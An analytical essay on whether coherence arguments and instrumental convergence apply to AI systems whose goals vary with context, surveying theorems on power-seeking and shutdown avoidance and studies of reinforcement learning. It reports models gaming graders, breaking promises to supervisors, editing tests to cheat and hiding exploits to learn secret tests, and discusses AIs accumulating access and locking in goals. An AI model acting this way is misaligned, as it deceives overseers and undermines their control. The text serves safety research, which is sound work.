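In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts this reasoning as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. That connection may lie in the kind of utility function involved. Shah's U is a list of what the agent does, and it predicts nothing that isn't already on the list. A function that scores the balance of a bank account at the end of the year is much simpler, and it predicts what the agent will do in situations that nobody has observed. Shah grants much of this. If a system contains an explicit utility function, he would expect the function to be fairly simple and the behaviour usually to be goal-directed. He also thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. But he argues that this expectation rests on facts about people, training and the world, and that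 the axioms contribute almost nothing to it.

### A theorem about distant goals

The most precise reply to Shah is Wentworth and Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem*. They take coherence to mean that an agent maximises utility over a specified kind of thing, not just that some utility function fits its behaviour. The kind of thing they specify is the state of the world at a final time T.

The theorem concerns an agent that moves from state to state for a fixed number of steps. Its current state and action determine the next state, and only the final state has any value. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state at every time. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where all final states are equally valuable.

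Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends in the kitchen, so its policy is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as valuable as the hall and the study. The same reasoning applies when it starts in the hall or the study, so the policy can be optimal only for a goal that gives all three rooms equal value.

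The general proof works backwards from the final states. Let V[S, t] be the best final value the agent can still reach from state S at time t. It is the largest V[S′, t+1] among the states S′ the agent can move to next. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value. Suppose the agent can move to either A or B from each of two states, and the policy picks A from one and B from the other. Then V[A, t] must be at least V[B, t] and also at most V[B, t], so the two are equal. The final states the policy reaches from A and from B must then be equally valuable. Each such inconsistency adds an equality between final states. If these equalities link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if every final state has the same value. Wentworth and Lorell also show that if some final states remain unlinked, the policy is optimal for some non-uniform values.

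The theorem involves no traders, so it avoids the common objection that nobody in real life offers money pumps. It also has an approximate version, in which a nearly optimal agent can be inconsistent only between final states of nearly equal value.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, however. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its current state, which every real agent is. The proof also needs the rule that nothing counts before time T. If rewards along the way can be chosen freely, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards, as in Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell regard this as informative, because it means that a system that looks incoherent must be pursuing mostly short-range objectives, if it is pursuing any. The robot that stays put, for example, may simply dislike moving. The theorem therefore describes what an agent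 must be like if it cares about distant outcomes and pursues them well. It gives no reason to think that a particular AI cares about them, so anyone using it in an argument about risk has to establish that separately.

### When utility depends on the context

A contextual utility function u(o, c) assigns a number to each outcome o in each context c, so the same outcome can score high in one context and low in another. If the context never changes how the agent ranks outcomes or lotteries over them, the agent has the same preferences in every context.

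Suppose an AI buys parts for a factory. In the mornings its instructions stress quality, and it values a batch of premium parts, A, at $5 and a batch of standard parts, B, at $2. In the afternoons they stress simplicity, and it values A at $2 and B at $5. A supplier will exchange either batch for the other for $1. One morning the AI has B and $10. It pays $1 to exchange B for A, leaving it with A and $9. In the afternoon it pays another $1 to switch back, leaving it with B and $8. The next morning it again starts with B, but has $2 less than the day before.

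The supplier can repeat this only because the parts stay in the warehouse when the instructions change. If the morning and afternoon AIs each had their own warehouse and budget, each would make one exchange, get the parts it wanted and have no reason to pay again. Many conversations with a language model are separate in this way. Each begins without any goods from earlier conversations, and the preferences in one never act on the purchases made in another. Shared memory, shared files or a shared bank account would remove this protection. The supplier must also wait for the context to change or change it. But a supplier who could rewrite the AI's instructions would have little reason to use a money pump. Bales points out that real exploitation usually works through false information or threats, and the axioms don't protect against either.

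Whether the missing $2 is a loss depends on what the AI values. The AI may have a single ranking of outcomes together with their contexts. It would then want premium parts while quality is the priority and standard parts while simplicity is. Suppose it assigns a value of 5 to having A in the morning or B in the afternoon, and 2 to having B in the morning or A in the afternoon. This ranking is complete and transitive, and extending it to lotteries by expected utility satisfies the other axioms too. Over a full day, the AI gets 5 + 5 − 2 = 8 by making both exchanges and 5 + 2 = 7 by keeping either batch throughout, so the $2 pays for a service, like the fare for the round trip.

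If the better batch were still worth $5 but the other were worth $3.50, keeping one batch all day would be worth $8.50 and exchanging only $8. An AI that considered only the current context would still pay $1 to exchange, since it would gain $1.50 in value, but one that looked ahead would decline. A single evaluator with foresight can't be led round the cycle at a loss, however much its choices vary from morning to afternoon.

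The AI may instead be a succession of evaluators. In the morning it wants the factory to end up with premium parts, whatever its instructions say later, and in the afternoon it wants the factory to end up with standard parts. Both evaluators prefer B and $10 to B and $8, but they end up with B and $8. Both would have preferred the result of refusing every exchange, so together they have followed a dominated strategy.

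Thornley's policy does not protect them so easily. It would forbid the afternoon evaluator to accept B and $8, because that is worse than the B and $10 that the AI gave up in the morning. But the afternoon evaluator strictly prefers B and $8 to the A and $9 it now has, so it would have to act against its own preference to follow the policy. Thornley's proof that this never happens assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same between choices. The policy would work if the AI had a preferential gap between the two batches and its instructions only determined which one it chose.

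The toy theorem can't be used to choose between these descriptions either, because applying it requires first deciding whether the context is part of what the AI cares about. If the final state consists only of the parts in the warehouse, a policy that heads for A under one set of instructions and B under the other is consistent only if A and B have equal value. If the final state also records which instructions are in force, and the AI can't change them, that requirement disappears.

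This matters for risk because the single evaluator is a coherent agent. It could save money in the morning for use in the afternoon, and it might want power in every context for the sake of all of them. An observer who saw its choices reverse with its instructions could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had no stable preferences. The succession of evaluators has no common goal, but each evaluator has a motive to restrict what the next one can do.

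To tell the two apart, we would have to observe what the AI does in one context to affect another. In the morning, the single evaluator would give up a little to make sure that standard parts were available by the afternoon. The morning member of a succession would instead give up something to lock in the premium parts, or to stop anyone from changing its instructions.

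## Whether training for hard tasks produces coherence

No theorem rules out an AI whose aims change with its instructions, but training might make such an AI unlikely. Developers increasingly train models on long, difficult tasks. Some people expect this training to produce coherent agents, while others expect systems that can finish long tasks but whose aims differ between contexts.

### Grace's argument for a pressure

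Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but she denies that this makes coherence useless for prediction. Coherence can make some behaviours likelier than others without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on what happens inside it. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agrees.

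Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys someone a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The customer now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes the upgrade was for. If the assistant cares about the customer's money and access to the gym but weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. An observer could also explain its choices by supposing that it likes agreeing to things.

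Grace thinks this pressure could act in three ways. The agent may notice the waste and revise its own preferences, its designers or a selection process may favour more consistent versions, and consistent agents may do better in competition. She expects such changes to leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It would then waste less and pursue roughly the same aims more forcefully.

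Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because she doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument is also weaker for preferences that vary with context. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner may have a reason to change it, though. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have spent $2 more than they needed to. But an owner who wants different behaviour on different days has a reason to keep the variation, and many customers want a model to behave differently in different roles.

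Grace also doubts that an incoherent agent's own preferences give it reason to become coherent. Suppose it is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It may trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, losing a dollar without objecting to either trade. But these valuations also imply that $1 is worth as much to it as $2, so it is unclear whether the agent is any worse off. The same reasoning applies to anything else it values in dollars. An agent that implicitly values everything equally has no more reason to become coherent than to become less so. People don't seem to reason this way, and many appear to grow more consistent over time, but an AI need not share that tendency.

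This doubt is strongest against the idea that agents will correct themselves. A company that sells the gym assistant judges waste by its customers' standards, and it will want to fix the assistant whatever the assistant's own preferences imply. The doubt therefore doesn't rule out pressure from designers and competitors, but that pressure acts mainly on inconsistencies that leave somebody worse off.

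### What long tasks demand

The work that companies want AI to do is another reason to expect coherence. Developing a drug might take thousands of actions in chemistry, statistics, law and purchasing. If the system's aim kept changing, its actions would undo one another. The more actions a task needs, and the more fields and time it spans, the more the system doing it has to resemble an agent with that task as its goal. The system also has to keep to the task when others try to divert it, for instance by tricking it into emptying its bank account. On this argument, long tasks require coherence, so companies that compete to automate longer tasks are selecting for it.

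The evaluation organisation METR measures this kind of progress with a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. A long horizon is evidence of coherence within a task, since a model that lost track of its aim every hour would rarely finish a day's work.

Horizons can also lengthen because models make fewer mistakes. Suppose a task has n steps, any mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The model completes the task with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99 this falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 after about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer without any change in the model's goals. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so the actual relationship is less simple. Like Stockfish's persistence, a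 long horizon is not evidence of cross-context coherence.

The opposing case is that capability mostly requires knowledge of the world, whereas coherence requires knowing and revising oneself. People who want influence earn money, study relevant subjects and befriend powerful people, while people who want to resolve their inner conflicts might take long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted, or try unfamiliar things to see whether they like them. These activities compete for time, and some people who pursue inner coherence accomplish little else. A mind with limited computing power would face a similar trade-off. Children and language models also absorb many habits from others long before they can examine them, so a skilled system starts out as a tangle of habits it doesn't understand.

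Defenders of the task argument reply that coherence mostly means not defeating one's own purposes, which can be numerous and vague, and that it has little to do with introspection. Someone who is good at making money acts fairly consistently while doing so, and may never have reflected on anything deeper. This seems right, but it again concerns coherence within a task. It doesn't show that the person wants the same things at work and at home.

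### Coherent processes and coherent minds

The two sides disagree less once they distinguish a coherent mind from a coherent process. For a language model, the mind would be the weights, and the process is one run with its instructions, notes and tools. A run that develops a drug has to keep its steps aimed at the drug. A rival company might use the same weights in another run to try to overturn the drug's patent. Both runs can be highly coherent, and neither task requires the weights to favour one company over the other.

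Critics of the coherent-agent picture can therefore accept most of the task argument and still deny that training gives the weights a goal of their own. If training had given models a lasting desire to complete tasks, they might be expected to look for more tasks or persuade users to assign more. The critics say models do little of this and mostly try to follow the instructions they are given.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how companies use the models. If each job gets a fresh run, the coherent process ends with the job. A run that continues for months and accumulates memories may last much longer than any run in training, and its aims could drift or its behaviour could become incoherent. Training on long tasks may also build general habits into the weights, such as conserving budget and protecting files, because these would help a model that often works for weeks at a time. The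 model could then carry these habits into tasks where nobody wants them.

A system can also become more capable while its parts fit together less well. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of research from Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggests distinguishing absolute from relative coherence. Absolute coherence is the ability to combine many actions or ideas for some purpose. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together, compared with what small rearrangements of them could achieve. Google can do far more than it could when it had fewer than ten employees, but it has probably lost relative coherence. Long tasks require absolute coherence, and a company can apparently have a lot of it even when its departments work against each other.

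### Values as habits tied to contexts

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and others developed, describes how one set of weights could hold many aims. It treats values as contextually activated heuristics, or shards. When a system receives reward, training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action in that kind of situation. Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing tests when it writes code and for pleasing users when it chats. The model may acquire a habit of satisfying tests when coding and a habit of agreeing with people in conversation. A frustrated user may activate both during a coding session. Because the relative strength of the two habits changes with context, no fixed weighting of them describes the model in every situation.

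*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the selection of such habits more generally. A pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected, and patterns that were likely before training start with an advantage. A motivation in this model can be as small as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one. An AI could have many such motivations and no coherent long-term goal.

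Some people expect shards with long-term aims to take over eventually. A shard that plans ahead can anticipate when an impulsive one will become active and take steps beforehand to thwart it, much as someone might leave a credit card at home before going out. The impulsive shard can't do the same. Several far-sighted shards might also bargain and agree on a joint plan, which would make the whole system behave more like a single agent.

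The prediction that long-term shards will win assumes that a mind's current aims shape its development more than its training data and surroundings do. Training may never reward long-range behaviour, or it may strengthen habits that hold such behaviour in check. People often distrust someone who pursues long-term goals without firm short-term rules, and developers may feel the same about models. A long-term shard in a released language model also has few ways to change the other shards, because the weights normally stay fixed. It could leave notes in a memory file, or try to influence the data that developers use for later training. The prediction is therefore much more plausible for systems that manage their own memory or help to train their successors.

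### Counting the possibilities

Some critics argue by counting that trained systems will have context-dependent aims. Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes, with no ties, and can rank them differently in each of four contexts. There are 6 possible rankings, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible patterns, and only 6 of them use the same ranking in every context. With r rankings and c contexts, the share of patterns with one fixed ranking is 1/rᶜ⁻¹, which is about one in ten million for three outcomes and ten contexts. A language model's contexts include every text it could receive, so the share is practically zero. The critics infer that a network with random weights starts with a strong bias towards context-dependent aims, and that training need not remove it.

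The "Hot Mess" paper, a study of how models' errors vary between attempts, makes a similar argument about dynamical systems, which are systems whose states change over time according to some rule. It argues that the systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems. Roughly, this means that a randomly chosen system has zero chance of being one of them, just as a dart has zero chance of hitting one exact point on a board.

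*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies, quoting an answer from the language model Claude Opus 4.5, that training doesn't pick systems at random. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, so counting would lead us to expect that language models can't write sentences. Developers use a highly directed process to search for useful behaviour, so a count that gives every possible system equal weight has little bearing on the result.

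This defeats the argument that relies on counting alone, but training can only select among differences that affect the score. Suppose a developer rewards two agents for getting from A to D, and the best route runs through B and C. The first agent wants to reach B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. The second wants to reach D from the start and works out the route. Their actions and scores are identical, so this training favours neither. If someone closes the path from B to C, the second agent will look for a detour, but the first may keep trying to reach C.

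Closing paths at random during training would change this. The agent with a separate want at each step would need a new habit for every obstacle, while a single desire for D would handle them all. Varied training can therefore favour a single aim over many local habits. But developers vary the destinations as well as the obstacles, and a model that always wanted D would do badly on a task that ends at E. In every task, someone gives an instruction and something scores the result. A model could therefore do well across all of them either by doing what the instruction asks or by doing whatever earns a high score.

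### What reinforcement learning amplifies

Several recent studies try to predict which traits will spread during reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures a trait in each individual, w is the individual's fitness, and a bar marks an average. In this case, the individuals are a model's attempts at problems. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at maths problems and 20 contain flattery. By coincidence, 15 of those 20 are correct, compared with 40 of the other 80. If training kept only the 55 correct attempts, the share with flattery would rise from 20% to about 27%, although nobody had rewarded flattery. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. Their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language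 models trained with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar rule for behaviours. In each training batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the share of attempts that show it and Ā is how far those attempts score above average. A related equation for the reward, fitted to one training run, predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

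Training can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in a puzzle world with small models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. When the right action was rare, each training run either learned it everywhere or didn't learn it at all. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action succeeded, and about 35 such groups gave even odds of learning it. If large models are similar, a long-range strategy would have to appear and succeed a fair number of times before training could make it common.

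A rare strategy can still gain more than a common one if it works in every environment. Suppose a developer divides N training batches equally among m environments. A local trick appears in 10% of attempts, but only in one environment. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader wants, appears in 1% of attempts in all of them. If both raise the score by the same amount, then under the rule from the Beam report, the trick's total gain is proportional to 0.10 × N/m and the general strategy's to 0.01 × N, as long as their shares of attempts stay near the starting values. With one environment, the trick gains ten times as much. With ten environments they tie, and with a hundred the general strategy gains ten times as much. If the general strategy began ten times rarer, they would tie at a hundred environments.

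*Physics of RL* studies this effect in a mathematical toy model. When training in the model is diverse enough, reward-seeking can prevail even from a very low starting probability. The boundary between the cases where it prevails and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common and tests it across several training pipelines.

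The idea that varied training favours general strategies only partly supports the coherent-agent picture. Arithmetic and careful checking also work across environments, but they aren't goals. The calculation above also assumes that practising a general strategy in one environment strengthens it in all the others. If what a model learns is tied to its context, each environment will strengthen a separate version of the strategy, and the advantage of generality will shrink or disappear.

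### Reward-seeking in a training run of o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for such a strategy in a real training run. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

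Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, including news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the users, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described what the authorities wanted but not how AI systems responded. The researchers then compared the two copies' behaviour to measure how far the model sided with the grader.

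The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They used three choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. For each style choice, they retrained a model on every pairing of authorities in both directions, making 36 models per checkpoint, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some other evaluations.

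Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could then complete its work only by using it. OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
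|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint may have had one aim, a high score, even though its values seem to differ under the two beliefs. It would then have applied that aim to different facts, like the single evaluator that buys premium parts in the morning and standard parts in the afternoon. The shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

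Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, since a model might think about graders when it codes and about users' satisfaction when it chats. So the experiments provide evidence of an aim that carried across a number of coding tasks, but they don't show that the model is coherent across contexts.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose training they knew more about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The researchers also trained three models to please a known authority. The method identified the right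 authority every time on short Python tasks, but on the other three evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

There are also signs of the behaviour outside these experiments. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Sol was persistent enough, but it sometimes persisted in pursuing a higher score instead of doing the task.

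The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is still thin, since it comes from one run of one family of models and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The o3 result may depend on the amount or kind of training, or the method may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous.

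Even a thoroughly reward-seeking model might not be the agent that the risk arguments describe. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker seeks a high reward on the current episode, meaning its current attempt. Two runs of such a model have the same kind of aim but no common goal, like two salespeople who each want their own commission. Neither run has a reason to give up its own score for the other's. A model that pleased its grader only to avoid modification, or to gain influence later, would have such a reason. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish these two kinds of model, because both do what they believe the grader rewards while the grader is watching.

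## Which risk arguments need a single stable goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with different goals tend to want some of the same means, just as two salespeople who each want their own commission may both want a bigger travel budget. Whether it holds for an AI whose goals change with the context depends on which version of the thesis is meant and on which goal the AI will have when it uses the means it has gained.

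### Three claims in one thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. He argued that some things would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, which later writers often group together as power. He also holds that an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both ideas are right, someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals can still predict some of its behaviour.

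Thorstad divides the thesis into claims of increasing strength:

1. Goal Realization: several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

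Bostrom infers the second claim from the first. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of punishment, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, which is much stronger still. Most people want money, few rob banks, and very few want total control over humanity. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin thinks even the starting point needs more work, because such arguments depend on an account of what it is to promote a goal.

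Goals that vary with context weaken the link between the first two claims. Power that an AI acquires today furthers its current goal only if the AI is still pursuing that goal, or a similar one, when it uses the power.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known formal result in support of the thesis. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ times its full value, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal for a given set of rewards if no other policy earns a higher discounted total.

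Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over the rewards it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total the agent can earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible rewards, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so the power of that state is 1/2, the average of a single reward. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards.

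The theorem applies when one state's possible futures include a copy of another's, meaning a set of futures that matches once the states are relabelled. The rewards don't have to be uniform. Across all the ways of redistributing any given set of rewards among the states, the state with more options has more power than the other at least as often as the reverse. If the two states also lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach any other way, heading for the region with more options is optimal at least as often as heading for the other. Shutdown is usually the region with fewer options, because it has only one possible future.

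A small example illustrates this counting. An agent can shut down, which gives one outcome, or continue and later choose among three other outcomes. The four outcomes have rewards of 9, 5, 3 and 1 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, 6 assign the 9 to shutdown. In the other 18, or 3/4 of cases, the agent does best by continuing. The probability is also 3/4 if the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, since each outcome is equally likely to be the best.

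In this setting the same rewards apply at every step, and the agent has to give weight to later rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state, so keeping options open has no value to it.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. The theorem concerns options and shutdown, and avoiding shutdown matters mainly once an AI has already set out to disempower people, because it explains why they can't switch the AI off. Turner and colleagues go further only by conjecturing that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. But by "power" they mean only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is also useful to an agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea.

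The second objection is that the threat might have an easy fix. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the shutdown example, replacing the single shutdown outcome with ten harmless ones cuts the share of cases in which continuing is best from 3/4 to 3/13, or about 23%.

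If defenders accept this result, developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Defenders can instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks defenders who make it can no longer rely on the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. The reply seems right for many goals. An AI that wants to run a factory would be indifferent between counting sheep and counting goats, and if it values all ten harmless outcomes equally, the figure goes back to 3/4. But defenders would then be relying on a claim about what AIs will want, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

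Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by redistributing rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could have these values the other way round, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that most possible value functions favor a crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

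This is the most serious of the three objections. Training does not pick goals at random, so counting possible goals is no better evidence for power-seeking than it was for context-dependent aims.

Turner and colleagues expected later work to cover learned policies as well as optimal ones. Turner took up that task in a 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two other extensions. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that a broad class of decision-makers tends to seek power if their objective can vary across a family of goals. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar's result comes closer to answering Thorstad because it considers only goals that training would not have excluded. But it still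 assumes that the agent carries one learned goal into the new situation, which critics of the coherent-agent picture doubt.

### What can be predicted from random goals

Two philosophers have tested the thesis in more general settings than Turner and colleagues used. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires drawn at random from the space of all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, allow more choices later, or preserve its present desires.

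The second bias explains the 3/4 in the shutdown example, but it isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia that commits to whole plans in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also finds no general bias towards resources, technology or self-improvement. And an act may be improbable even if a bias favours it. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

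Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney considers an expected-utility maximiser with random goals and counts the agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position expands the possibilities of another in every direction, the agent is almost certain to prefer it, and may give something up or take some risk to get there. Real choices are rarely like this, because gaining some options usually means losing others.

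When two positions involve trade-offs, it may be impossible to say which gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 only needs to avoid the bad outcome, so it prefers A, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 needs to secure the good outcome, so it prefers B, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Nobody can therefore predict which position a random agent will choose without knowing more about its goals.

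The ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is an exception. Tarsney argues that most expected-utility maximisers would seek it, unless they already had very good prospects or had to give up too much to try. The thesis is therefore most informative about an AI with a good chance of taking over, and much less so about AIs in a world with many powerful parties, where none has a realistic chance of such control.

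Tarsney makes the standard assumption that the agent is certain its utilities will not change. Critics of the coherent-agent picture reject that assumption, so the result matters most to them in cases where the assumption fails.

### When another goal makes the later choice

Suppose the agent in the shutdown example knows that it will make the later choice based on an unrelated goal. For its present goal, continuing then amounts to drawing one of the three outcomes at random. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the average reward of those three outcomes is as likely to be below the reward for shutdown as above it, so continuing is best in only half of cases.

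If the agent can lock in its present goal, the figure returns to 3/4. This gives it a motive to lock in the goal whenever it prefers one of the three outcomes to shutdown. If locking in does not itself reduce the reward, it raises the agent's expected reward from about 0.64 to 0.80.

There are also cases in between. Let q be the probability that the present goal will still be in charge. The reward for shutdown is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that continuing beats it equals the average value of continuing:

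q × 3/4 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 + q/4

If a goal has a 0.9 probability of surviving each change of context, it has about a 0.35 probability of surviving ten changes, and continuing is best in about 59% of cases. Goal changes therefore weaken long plans. An AI that expects to have a different goal next month has little reason to spend this month on a takeover, unless it can finish quickly or control what its later goal will be.

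In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. One reader replies that AIs may still judge the future by their present values. The reader adds that humans roughly do this too, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't.

The shutdown calculation so far assumes an agent that judges the later choice by its present goal. Another agent might want to satisfy whatever goal it has at the time. If it continues, it will choose whichever of the three outcomes its new goal ranks highest, which is worth 3/4 on average. Shutdown is worth more than that in only 1/4 of cases. So, if it makes sense to compare the two goals on one scale, this agent avoids shutdown as often as an agent with a fixed goal, but has no motive to lock anything in.

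A simpler reason that context-bound goals may not prevent power-seeking is that the thesis was always about many different goals. Suppose a company uses the same model for a series of month-long projects, each with its own goal and instructions. In every project, the model finds that wider access to the company's systems would help, and asks for it. If nobody withdraws the access afterwards, it accumulates. Within a year the model may have access to almost everything, although no project needed that much and no goal lasted longer than a month.

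This version of convergence still needs goals that last long enough to benefit from the means. A goal that ended with each reply would give the model no reason to ask for access. Nor is accumulated access a conspiracy, since the March project has no reason to help the April project. The company is in danger if one project uses what the others have left behind, or if it comes to depend on the model so heavily that it can no longer take the access back. (Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment counts power-seeking in aggregate, so it doesn't require one system to do everything.)

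### Values without a unitary optimiser

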